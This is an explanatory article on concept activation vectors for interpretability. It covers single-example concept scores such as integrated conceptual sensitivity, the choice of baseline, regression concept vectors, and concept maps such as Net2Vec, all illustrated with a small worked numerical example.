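# Concept attribution for single examples and locations using concept activation vectors

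## From a class-level concept score to a single image

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that represents a concept people can name, such as "striped" or "spotted". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a method that uses them, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV can measure how sensitive a classifier's "zebra" output is to stripes, giving one number for the whole class of zebra images.

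Many practical questions concern a single case, such as one misclassified photograph or one patient's scan. Since 2017, researchers have extended TCAV to score a concept for one example and to map where in the input the concept matters. These extensions take most of their parts from TCAV and the rest from two techniques for explaining individual predictions, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

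### Activations, channels and feature maps

An image classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. The last layer outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. To study a layer $l$, we split the network at that layer into two functions. The first, $f_l$, maps an image $x$ to the layer's activations, and the second, $h_{l,k}$, maps those activations to the logit of class $k$. An analyst can then vary the activations directly, without having to find an image that would produce them.

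Most of this work uses convolutional networks, in which a layer's activations form a grid with several numbers at every position. Each channel of the layer applies one learned filter across the whole grid, and the results make up that channel's feature map. A layer with a 14 × 14 grid and 512 channels therefore has 512 feature maps and 100,352 activations. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) points out that positions in the grid correspond to patches of the input, so a high value in the top left of a feature map reflects something in the top left of the photograph. Drawing a map from the activations depends on this correspondence. It is coarser in deep layers, where each position draws on a larger patch. Consistent with this, *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) reports finer-grained maps in earlier layers.

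Depth also affects which concepts a layer represents. Kim and colleagues tested how well a linear classifier could pick out various concepts at each layer of an image network. Accuracy for colours was high at every layer, while accuracy for objects rose towards the output. Each concept score therefore applies to a particular layer, which the analyst has to choose.

### Building a concept activation vector

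The analyst defines the concept by example. For "striped", the analyst collects one set of photographs of striped things and a second set without the concept, usually random photographs. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes, and the pictures don't have to come from its training data. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search engine for some concepts.

The network processes both sets up to layer $l$, and the analyst trains a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine, to separate the two groups of activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The CAV is the unit vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the striped examples.

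A simpler recipe skips the classifier and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_C = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

where $\mu^{+}$ is the mean activation of the concept examples and $\mu^{-}$ the mean of the others. A variant, *FastCAV* (2025), subtracts the mean of all the examples together, which changes the length of the vector but leaves its direction alone. The classifier and the difference of means can point in noticeably different directions. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared them on concepts that they had inserted into images themselves, so that they could measure the true direction; the classifier separated the examples better and the difference of means lay closer to that direction. The choice of recipe therefore affects what the vector represents.

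Kim and colleagues flattened the whole layer into one list, so their CAV has a separate weight for every channel at every position, or 100,352 weights in the layer described above. Such a CAV can weight the same stripe differently in different corners, which makes it awkward for finding stripes wherever they occur. De Santis and colleagues average the CAV over the positions to get a pooled CAV, with one weight per channel. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Net2Vec, an earlier method that Schwalbe reviews, gets a vector of similar form by learning it from single grid positions.

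### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

Suppose the network has processed a photograph of a zebra, and the analyst nudges the activations at layer $l$ a tiny distance along the "striped" CAV. The zebra logit will rise, fall or stay put. Kim and colleagues define conceptual sensitivity as the rate of that change:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \varepsilon v_C) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C$$

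Here $C$ is the concept and $k$ is the class. In practice, people compute the right-hand form, which is the dot product of the CAV with the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations. A positive value means that moving the activations slightly toward "striped" would increase the zebra logit.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this value is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{n^{+}}{n}$$

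where $n$ is the number of images labelled $k$, and $n^{+}$ counts those among them whose conceptual sensitivity is above zero. If 170 out of 200 zebra photographs have positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.85. According to Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, values near 1, 0.5 and 0 indicate a mostly positive, a neutral and a mostly negative influence.

Any two sets of pictures will yield a CAV, even random ones. One safeguard is to check the classifier's accuracy, since poor separation suggests that the layer has not learned the concept. Kim and colleagues added a statistical test. They train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if the resulting TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) found in *Best of both worlds* that the released code instead compares the scores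 with those of CAVs trained on random images.) In one layer of an image network, the test rejected a high score for "dotted" in zebras. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept for the class.

### What the class score leaves out

Kim and colleagues deliberately designed TCAV to explain whole classes. They wanted to avoid explanations that hold for one picture but contradict those for the next, and to let people reach a general conclusion without inspecting pictures one at a time. As a result, the score is of little use for explaining a single picture. In the invented case above, 30 of the 200 zebras lack a positive sensitivity to stripes, but the score of 0.85 does not identify them. De Santis and colleagues discuss a photograph of an ox that a network labelled a dalmatian. A high score for "spotted" across dalmatian photographs would make it reasonable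 to suspect that spots misled the network on this ox, but would not establish that they did.

Conceptual sensitivity is defined for each image separately, but Schrouff and colleagues explain why reporting it directly is unsatisfactory. Sensitivity is a slope at one point, and it does not measure how much the concept contributed to the network's output. A push along the CAV might take a probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. The scale of the slopes is also unknown in advance, which is why TCAV keeps only their signs. Schrouff and colleagues instead propose integrated conceptual sensitivity, which measures change relative to a reference point.

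Keeping only the sign of each sensitivity discards its size, so sensitivities of 0.01 and 10 each count as one positive image. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, "grass" and "dimples" could have identical TCAV scores for the golf ball class even if one contributes far more to the prediction. Kim and colleagues had noted that a different measure could take magnitude into account. Using only signs can also make scores for nearly neutral concepts unstable.

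Conceptual sensitivity also doesn't show which part of an image it comes from. It is one number for the whole input, even though it is computed from activations arranged in a spatial grid. If a zebra stands on a striped rug, neither the image's sensitivity to stripes nor the class-level score distinguishes the animal's stripes from the rug's. De Santis and colleagues also see this as a problem of trust, because without a location it is hard to check that a high score comes from the intended concept.

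### Detection and contribution

A method for single images and locations can address two different questions: where in an image the network detects the concept, and how much the concept counts toward the prediction for that image.

A concept map detects a concept by showing where the activations resemble it, and the map is the same for every class. A concept contribution is a number that estimates how much the concept adds to the output for a given class, and a contribution map spreads such an estimate over the image. Both change with the class. For the zebra on the rug, a good concept map for "striped" should mark both the animal and the rug. The contribution map for "zebra" might mark only the animal, and the one for "rug" might mark only the rug. Elisha and colleagues frame the problem similarly, treating the vector, the concept's location and its contribution to a class as separate things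 to compute.

There is good evidence that a network can detect a concept without using it to make its prediction. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) pasted a microscope lens into skin-cancer images. They compared a network trained without the lens to one trained on data in which 40% of the melanoma images had it, which learned to use the lens as a shortcut. They then measured how much of the variation in each layer the lens accounted for. Both networks encoded the lens in their early layers because it was present in the test images. The clean network filtered it out over its last few layers, while in the other network it still accounted for a large share of the variation at the logit. A concept map drawn from an early layer could therefore mark the lens in both networks, even though only one relied on it.

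### Pixel attribution, integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Contribution methods for concepts borrow from pixel attribution, which scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a prediction and usually displays the scores as a heatmap. Some pixel attribution methods cover parts of the input and measure how the output changes; others work backward through the network from the output, or use gradients. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what about them mattered, and viewers can guess wrong. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with written captions and asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. They answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

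Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, is a remedy for slopes that flatten out. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives $x$ no credit for an output that it plainly produced. IG instead fixes a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image, and averages the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

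$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the average gradient in the example is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution to $x$ is 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. The results depend on the baseline, which the analyst must choose. The formula also applies to quantities other than pixels. De Santis and colleagues apply it to feature maps, using all activations at zero as the baseline.

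*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the score of one class backward, layer by layer, and each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that fed it. A common rule divides relevance in proportion to what each unit contributed, so if two units contributed 3 and 1 to a third unit with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. A small constant, epsilon, keeps the results from becoming extremely large when the contributions nearly cancel. Ideally, the total relevance is the same at every layer. Relevance can be negative where part of the input is evidence against the class. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks computing the same function can receive different relevance values, because the rules depend on how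 the network is wired. LRP is still used, and *HiLRP* (2026) adapts it to vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, while keeping the total relevance constant across layers.

### A four-position example

A small invented network will make the later calculations easy to follow. The layer under study has two channels and a grid of four positions, with these activations:

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
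|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (top left) | 5 | 0 |
| 2 (top right) | 0 | 5 |
| 3 (bottom left) | 5 | 5 |
| 4 (bottom right) | 0 | 0 |

The CAV for the concept "striped" has one weight per channel, 0.6 for channel 1 and 0.8 for channel 2. To compute the logit for the class "zebra", the network averages each channel over the four positions, multiplies the averages by 2 and −1, and adds the results. Both averages are 2.5, so the logit is 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. Channel 2 has the larger weight in the CAV but a negative weight in the zebra logit.

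## Scoring a concept for one example

The simplest way to score a concept for one image is to report the conceptual sensitivity that TCAV already computes for that image, keeping both its size and its sign. This takes one backward pass through the network. However, the score doesn't depend directly on how much of the concept the image contains.

### What raw sensitivity measures

The difficulty appears in the four-position example when the layer's activations are the two channel averages, 2.5 and 2.5. The gradient of the zebra logit is (2, −1) and the "striped" CAV is (0.6, 0.8), so the conceptual sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Neither the gradient nor the CAV depends on the photograph, so an image with no stripes would also get 0.4.

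The logit's sensitivity to a concept is also the same for every image at any layer whose activations reach the logit only through a weighted sum. Many convolutional networks end this way, with an average over positions followed by a single linear layer. The sensitivity at such a layer describes how the class relates to the concept in general and can't distinguish one image from another. Because its sign is the same for every image, the TCAV score for any one CAV can only be 0 or 1.

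Using the probability instead of the logit makes the sensitivity vary between images, but not usefully, because the sensitivity can fall when an image contains more of the concept. Suppose a two-class network converts its logit $z$ into a probability $p$ with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The sigmoid's slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. In the example, the logit of 2.5 gives a probability of 0.92 and a sensitivity of 0.028. Doubling every activation doubles the amount of the concept in the image and raises the probability to 0.993. The sensitivity then drops to 0.0027, about a tenth of its earlier value, because the sigmoid is flatter at that probability.

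In earlier layers, the gradient of the logit differs between images because nonlinear steps follow, so the sensitivity carries some information about the image. The sensitivity can still be close to zero where the output has levelled off.

### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues address this with integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), which applies the idea of integrated gradients to a concept. The calculation starts from a baseline activation $a'$ and the image's own activation $a = f_l(x)$. It has three steps:

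1. Subtract the baseline from the image's activation and take the dot product with the CAV, $(a - a') \cdot v_C$. This is the displacement along the concept, or how much further the image lies in the "striped" direction than the baseline does.
2. Move in a straight line from $a'$ to $a$, and average the conceptual sensitivity over all the points on the way.
3. Multiply the two results.

Written as one formula:

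$$\mathrm{ICS}_{C,k,l}(x) = \big[(a - a') \cdot v_C\big] \int_0^1 \nabla h_{l,k}\big(a' + \alpha (a - a')\big) \cdot v_C \, d\alpha$$

The function $h_{l,k}$ can return either the logit or the probability of class $k$. Schrouff and colleagues mostly use the probability, so their scores can be read as percentage points.

With a baseline of zero, the displacement in the four-position example is 2.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.8 = 3.5. The sensitivity is 0.4 everywhere on the path, so the score is 3.5 × 0.4 = 1.4, out of a logit of 2.5. The other 1.1 comes from the direction perpendicular to the CAV, (0.8, −0.6), where the displacement is 0.5 and the derivative is 2.2. Doubling all the activations doubles the "striped" score to 2.8, and an image with no activation scores zero. In a linear layer, scores differ between images only because of the displacement, which raw sensitivity leaves out.

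ICS is the attribution that integrated gradients would give the concept if the activation space were rotated so that one axis lay along the CAV. Computing integrated gradients for each channel and then projecting the results onto the CAV can give a different score. In the example, the channels receive attributions of 5 and −2.5, whose dot product with the CAV is 1.0, while the ICS is 1.4.

For most networks the integral has no exact solution, so people approximate it with an average over $M$ evenly spaced points on the path. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for explaining vision networks through concepts, uses 50 to 300 points for ordinary integrated gradients. Schrouff and colleagues used 50. The gradients can be computed in parallel, but a wide layer has hundreds of thousands of activations, so the intermediate copies may not all fit in memory.

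### Choosing a baseline

Several baselines are reasonable for ICS. The simplest are an all-black image, an all-white image, an image of random noise, and the average of many images. The network processes the chosen image up to layer $l$, and the resulting activations serve as $a'$.

A network can favor one class even when given an image that looks empty to a person. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, then tested it on the baseline images. It assigned a 62% probability of "vertical" to the black image and 100% to the white one. Noise images averaged 60%, but most were individually near 0% or 100%. With the white image as the baseline, no picture can increase the probability of "vertical" because it is already 100%.

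Language models have the same problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that integrated gradients for text usually starts from a vector of zeros or from padding, and the model never learned to treat either as missing information. The model in that paper learned by filling in hidden words, so it has a learned mask token that marks a position as unknown, and this token makes a natural baseline. Models that only predict the next word have no such token, and neither do most image classifiers.

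A maximum-entropy baseline deals with this by definition, because it is an activation close to $a$ at which the network's output is as uncertain as possible (a probability of 0.5 in a two-class network). The score then explains why the output moved away from maximum uncertainty.

Schrouff and colleagues also propose two baselines that depend on the concept. The concept-forgetting baseline subtracts a fixed amount of the CAV from the image's activation:

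$$a' = a - \lambda v_C$$

The concept-occluding baseline adapts the amount to the image. It moves the activation along the CAV until it reaches the boundary of the linear classifier that produced the CAV, where the classifier can't decide whether the concept is present:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v_C + b)\, v_C$$

Here $v_C$ has unit length and $b$ is the classifier's intercept, scaled by the same factor. An image with strong stripes loses a lot of them, while an image on the other side of the boundary gains some. The second image's displacement is therefore negative, and its score is usually negative for a concept that favours the class.

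The choice can matter more than the image does. The table applies four baselines to the same image, CAV and logit from the four-position example, with an intercept of −2 for the classifier and $\lambda = 1$:

| Baseline | Baseline activations | Displacement along CAV | ICS (logit) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 3.5 | 1.40 |
| Concept-occluding | (1.6, 1.3) | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Concept-forgetting | (1.9, 1.7) | 1.0 | 0.40 |
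| Maximum-entropy | (1.5, 3.0) | 0.2 | 0.08 |

Real networks show such differences too. Schrouff and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, one network to name the object and another to name the scene. They compared each concept's average ICS between the network whose task depended on the concept and the one whose task didn't. For "backpack" at the last layer, the gap was 0.75 with the concept-forgetting baseline, 0.18 with a black image and 0.05 with maximum entropy. Scores computed with different baselines are therefore not comparable, and a score reported without its baseline is hard to interpret.

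### Concept-forgetting as a before-and-after difference

For two of the baselines, the integral has an exact solution. The concept-forgetting case is the easier one. The path from $a'$ to $a$ runs exactly along the CAV and has length $\lambda$, so the displacement is $\lambda$ and the integral adds up the slope of the output in the direction of travel. Adding up a function's slope over a path gives the total change in the function:

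$$\mathrm{ICS} = \lambda \int_0^1 \nabla h_{l,k}(a' + \alpha \lambda v_C) \cdot v_C \, d\alpha = h_{l,k}(a) - h_{l,k}(a')$$

The analyst can compute the score without gradients by running the rest of the network on the original activation, running it again with some of the concept subtracted, and taking the difference. The same holds for the concept-occluding baseline, because that path also runs along the CAV. In the example, subtracting all 3.5 units of "striped" leaves activations of 0.4 and −0.3 and lowers the logit from 2.5 to 1.1, so the score is 1.4.

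*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes similar methods that express an image's activations as a coefficient for each concept, then set one coefficient at a time to zero to see how the output changes. The concept score RCAV also compares predictions before and after a perturbation, but keeps only the sign of the difference. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) used RCAV on scene classifiers and found that some seemingly irrelevant concepts had near-perfect scores. One possible explanation it gives is that their effects were consistent but very small. ICS would rank concepts with such small effects low because it keeps the size of the difference.

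A weakness of the before-and-after form is that the value of $\lambda$ is arbitrary. A small $\lambda$ barely changes the prediction, so every concept scores near zero, while a large one changes it so much that almost any direction looks relevant. Schrouff and colleagues left tuning $\lambda$ to future work.

The altered activation also may not correspond to any real image. The −0.3 in the example could not occur in a layer that sets negative values to zero, as many do. Schrouff and colleagues moved the activation across the concept boundary to its mirror image on the other side. They found an input that produced such activations but looked identical to the original. The concept classifier's output changed, while the network's prediction stayed the same. So the difference measures the effect of editing the activations, which may not match the effect of removing the stripes from the zebra.

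### Maximum entropy and the squared cosine

The other exact solution applies to the last layer of a two-class network, where the probability is $\sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, with $w$ the weights of the output and $b$ now its intercept. Call the logit $z = w \cdot a + b$. The nearest undecided point lies straight back along $w$, at

$$a' = a - z\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

The displacement along the CAV is therefore $z\,(w \cdot v_C)/\lVert w \rVert^2$. The derivative along the CAV is $w \cdot v_C$ times the slope of the sigmoid, and the average of that slope between a logit of 0 and a logit of $z$ is $(\sigma(z) - 0.5)/z$. Multiplying the two parts cancels $z$ and leaves

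$$\mathrm{ICS} = \left(\frac{w \cdot v_C}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)^2 \big(\sigma(z) - 0.5\big)$$

The term in the large brackets is the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the output weights. It is squared because the CAV appears twice, in the displacement and in the derivative.

Squaring makes small cosines much smaller. If the four-position network had two classes, the cosine for "striped" would be 0.18 and its square 0.032. The probability for the image differs by 0.42 from the undecided point, and the score attributes only 0.014 of that difference to the concept. With the zero baseline, where the network is also exactly undecided, the concept's score is 0.24. Schrouff and colleagues warn that, because of the square, a poorly estimated CAV can make the score very small.

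Squaring also removes the sign of the cosine, which is a bigger problem for interpretation. Suppose that "dotted" has a CAV of (0, 1), so it lies entirely along channel 2 and counts against zebra. With the zero baseline, its ICS is 2.5 × −1 = −2.5 on the logit. With the maximum entropy baseline, channel 2 has an activation of 3.0 at the baseline and 2.5 in the image, so the displacement is −0.5 and the ICS is −0.5 × −1 = +0.5. The concept now counts in favour of zebra because the image has slightly less of it than the baseline does.

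The arithmetic is correct, but a reader who sees a positive score for "dotted" will probably conclude that dots supported the class. In this setting, every concept has a positive score when the network favours the class and a negative score when it doesn't, unless the cosine is exactly zero. Reversing the CAV from "striped" to "not striped" doesn't change the score. The analyst also has to check the sign of the raw sensitivity to find out whether the concept supports or opposes the class.

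### Why the scores do not add up

ICS lacks the completeness of integrated gradients because it measures the share of one direction and leaves out the directions at right angles to it. For "striped" with the zero baseline, the missing share was 1.1. A layer with 512 channels has 511 of these other directions, and most of them don't correspond to a named concept.

The total also doesn't limit any single score. In the example, a concept whose CAV lies along channel 1 alone would score 2.5 × 2 = 5, which is twice the logit because channel 2 contributes −2.5. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no guaranteed bound, though they rarely saw values above 1 on the probability scale. An ICS of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that the concept accounts for 40% of the prediction.

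Scores for several concepts can't be added either. CAVs for related concepts, such as "striped" and "zigzagged", usually aren't at right angles, so part of the displacement along one also counts toward the other. With the concept-forgetting and occluding baselines, each score does equal the full change from the baseline, but the scores still can't be added because each concept has its own baseline. Integrated gradients over the coefficients described in *Sparks of Explainability* do sum to the full change if those coefficients are the only inputs to the rest of the network. This requires a set of concepts that can reconstruct the activations, which a few separately trained CAVs don't provide.

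### Testing a single score against chance

Even a meaningless concept gives an image some score, and the original TCAV test can't be used on a single image because it compares scores for a whole class. Schrouff and colleagues replace it with a test based on shuffled labels. They randomly resample the CAV's training images 100 times and fit one CAV to each resample. They then fit ten more CAVs to each resample after randomly shuffling the "concept" and "not concept" labels.

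To test whether the layer encodes the concept, the analyst checks that the real CAVs classify new pictures better than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. The shuffled CAVs also show what scores to expect by chance on a particular image. The analyst computes the image's ICS with every real and shuffled CAV and compares the two distributions. If they overlap, the score is not evidence that the concept affected this prediction more than an arbitrary direction would. Testing many concepts requires the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

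Schrouff and colleagues scored concepts for a cross between a donkey and a zebra, which the network did not label a zebra. The scores for every concept were about zero and overlapped the shuffled scores. In close-up photographs of zebras, the scores for "striped" were clearly separate from the shuffled scores, but those for "dotted" were not.

The two comparisons can give different results. In the network trained on the orientation of bars, CAVs separated red bars from green ones perfectly at every layer, although colour had almost no effect on the output and its ICS was close to zero.

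A score that fails the test is harder to interpret, because the CAV itself may be inaccurate. When Schrouff and colleagues applied ICS to large networks with few concept pictures, some scores fell below 0.1%. They suspect the cause is having far more activations than pictures. Many different directions then separate the pictures equally well, so the estimated CAVs vary widely. Two random directions in a space of 100,352 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.003. When they reduced the number of pictures per activation from 30 to 0.1 on the bar images, the gap between relevant and irrelevant networks fell from 45% to 15%. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures helped with the concept-forgetting baseline, mostly in deeper layers, but did little with the black-image baseline.

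The choice of random pictures also adds noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild conditions that, if the concept pictures stay the same, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. The variance of one image's conceptual sensitivity falls at the same rate, so using four times as many random pictures halves its typical error. The TCAV score may not improve in the same way, because the estimated sign can keep flipping for images with zero sensitivity. In this respect, a score for one example can be more stable than the class score built from such scores. The proof doesn't cover the choice of concept pictures, which are usually fewer and harder to collect.

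### Concepts that come as measurements

CAVs treat a concept as present or absent. In medicine, many of the concepts that matter are quantities, such as the size of cell nuclei or the curvature of blood vessels. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier behind the CAV with a regression. The analyst measures the quantity $c(x)$ in a few hundred images and finds the vector that best predicts it from the activations:

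$$c(x) = v_C \cdot f_l(x) + \text{error}$$

This regression concept vector (RCV), scaled to unit length, points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest. $R^2$, the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains, measures how well the regression fits. A value near zero suggests that the layer doesn't encode the concept and that the vector is close to random.

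The 2018 work examined a network that classifies small patches of breast lymph node tissue as tumour or not, with about 92% accuracy. Graziani and colleagues took 300 patches of breast tissue in which people had outlined the nuclei, and measured the nuclei's area, shape and several texture properties. The network had learned area and texture to some degree. Two shape measures, eccentricity (how elongated the nuclei are) and the Euler number (which counts holes in a shape), failed the check.

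The relevance score for one patch is the conceptual sensitivity with the RCV in place of the CAV. If the score for nuclei area is positive, moving the patch's activations toward larger nuclei would raise the probability of tumour, and the magnitude of the score gives the rate. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (*Concept attribution*, 2020) extended this to any number of classes by using the logit of each class. They also showed how a diagnostic tool could display the scores beside each suspicious patch, so that a physician can see which clinical factors raise or lower the prediction. In handwritten digits, they found that stretching a 3 vertically makes the network more likely to classify it as a 9, a 7 or a 5.

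These are raw sensitivities, so they measure how the output would change if the nuclei were larger, not how much the size of these nuclei contributed to it. As described earlier, at the layer just before the output of the tumour network, the sensitivity to a given concept must have the same sign for every patch, and it is largest for the patches about which the network is least certain. Graziani and colleagues suggested in 2018 that patches with unusual sensitivities may be difficult cases, and the slope of the sigmoid would produce that pattern for any concept. Putting an RCV into the ICS formula would give a contribution instead, since the formula only needs a direction.

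To summarise many images, Graziani and colleagues combine the quality of the fit with the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the sensitivities:

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

They then divide by the largest absolute value among the concepts, so that this bidirectional score runs from −1 to 1. The 2020 results for the tumour network were:

| Concept | TCAV score | Br |
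|---|---:|---:|
| Nuclei area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Texture contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Texture uniformity | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Texture correlation | 0.01 | −1.00 |

The two scores give opposite directions for nuclei area. Only about a third of the patches had a positive sensitivity, but the average was positive, probably because a few patches had large positive values. A physician looking at a single patch could easily see a sensitivity with the opposite sign from the one either score suggests. The formula also fails when all sensitivities are identical, as they are for logits at a linear output, because $\hat\sigma$ is then zero.

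In the last block of the tumour network, pooling activations over positions before the regression raised $R^2$ for texture uniformity from 0.50 to 0.62 with averages and 0.70 with maxima. In the first layer, average pooling reduced $R^2$ from around 0.3 to zero for all four concepts. Pooling is therefore a good default for deep layers only, although Graziani and colleagues recommend it more generally. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, improved the fit further. In a second network, which grades an eye disease of premature babies from images of retinal vessels, it raised $R^2$ for vessel diameter from 0.73 to 0.81 with pooled activations.

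Later studies have mostly used the summaries. *Sensitivity of CNN image analysis to multifaceted measurements of neurite growth* computed Br scores for six measurements of growing nerve fibres. *An interpretable semi-supervised framework for patch-based classification of breast cancer* used the technique to explain its classifier as a whole.

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, extended the regression approach to models that answer questions about images in words. A separate model that matches images with text rates how well each image fits each of some 20,000 English words, so nobody has to measure concepts by hand. Ridge regression then finds a vector for each word in the activations of the model under study. The class output is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant". Janizek and colleagues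 average the raw sensitivities over the images, keeping their size, and rank the words by this average.

Janizek and colleagues checked the ranking on models trained on simple coloured shapes, where they could change one feature and measure the effect on the model's answer. Across 800 conditions, the correlation between sensitivity and measured effect was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for each of six pairs of features, such as square and circle, but they found no significant positive correlation for the two position pairs (top/bottom and left/right). They note that heatmaps do well on position.

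## Maps of where a concept is detected

A concept map shows where a concept is detected, which a score such as 1.4 for "striped" doesn't show. It uses only the CAV and the part of the network up to layer $l$, so it doesn't depend on the class.

The two ways to map where a concept is detected are projection and tracing. Projection compares the activations at each grid position with the CAV and displays the results on the grid, which is quick but coarse. Tracing treats the concept score of the whole image as an output and uses a pixel attribution method to find the pixels that contribute to it. This can produce pixel-level maps, but their quality is limited by the quality of the attribution method.

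### Projecting each position onto the concept vector

Projection needs a CAV with one weight per channel. If $F_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$, and $v_i$ is the weight of that channel, the raw map is

$$M(p) = \sum_i v_i F_i(p)$$

In the four-position example, the "striped" weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Position 1 has activations of 5 and 0, so its value is 5 × 0.6 = 3. Position 2 gets 5 × 0.8 = 4, position 3 gets 3 + 4 = 7, and position 4 gets 0. The network detects stripes most strongly in the bottom left and not at all in the bottom right.

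The average of 3, 4, 7 and 0 is 3.5, which is also the dot product of the CAV with the two channel averages. The map therefore splits the concept score of the whole image exactly among the positions, and position 3 contributes half of it.

The value at a position depends on both how strong the activations are and how closely their direction matches the CAV. A position with activations of 50 and 0 would get 30, more than four times the value at position 3, although its direction matches the CAV much less closely. A region that excites many channels, such as a high-contrast edge, can therefore look bright on the maps of several unrelated concepts.

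In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) used this plain weighted sum to interpret directions they had discovered automatically, without example pictures. To turn a map into a mask, they kept the pixels above the 80th percentile. Computing that percentile separately for each picture marks a fifth of every picture, including those without the concept.

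### Learning the direction from masks

The earliest method of this kind, Net2Vec, starts from pictures in which people have outlined the concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, 682 of which had outlines they could use. For each concept and layer, the method works as follows:

1. Find a cutoff $T_i$ for each channel that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all images and positions.
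2. Replace each feature map with ones where the activation exceeds the cutoff and zeros elsewhere.
3. Learn one weight $w_i$ per channel, so that the weighted sum of these ones and zeros predicts whether each location lies inside the outline.

The predicted map is

$$M(p) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i \,\mathbb{1}[F_i(p) > T_i]\Big)$$

where the term in square brackets contributes 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sigmoid $\sigma$ exceeds 0.5 when the weighted sum is positive, and those locations form the predicted mask. During training, Fong and Vedaldi weighted the errors by the typical size of the concept, since otherwise a small object would count for little against a large background.

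If both cutoffs are 4 in the four-position example and training produces weights of −1 and 2, the weighted sums are −1, 2, 1 and 0, so the mask covers positions 2 and 3. The negative weight makes channel 1 count as evidence against the concept. With these cutoffs, an activation of 5 has the same effect as one of 50, which removes the problem of very strong activations but also discards information about strength.

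Fong and Vedaldi tested whether single channels represent concepts by comparing the learned combinations with the best single channel. The combinations did at least as well for 76% of concepts in the last convolutional layer of the network they studied most, and for 92% in the first. The exceptions mostly had few training pictures or were very small objects. A single channel also produced no mask on many images that contained the concept, because none of its activations exceeded the cutoff. Accuracy often peaked with a modest number of channels, about 8 for parts and materials and 16 for whole objects. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the 16-channel version as one of its baselines.

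Outlines take a lot of work to draw, and Fong and Vedaldi also learned vectors from whole-image labels. They averaged each feature map over its positions and trained a classifier on the averages. The two kinds of vector had different nearest neighbours, which matters for maps. With outlines, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were similar animals, "cat" and "horse", while with image labels they were "muzzle" and "paw", which appear in the same pictures as dogs.

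A likely reason is that an outline provides negative examples from within the same image. The grass beside the dog counts as "not dog", so the vector has to separate the two. When the label covers the whole image, the classifier can also use anything that tends to appear with dogs. Schwalbe accordingly considers image-level labels a weak basis for locating concepts, and attributes Net2Vec's ability to locate them to its use of single grid positions.

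### Maps from ordinary example pictures

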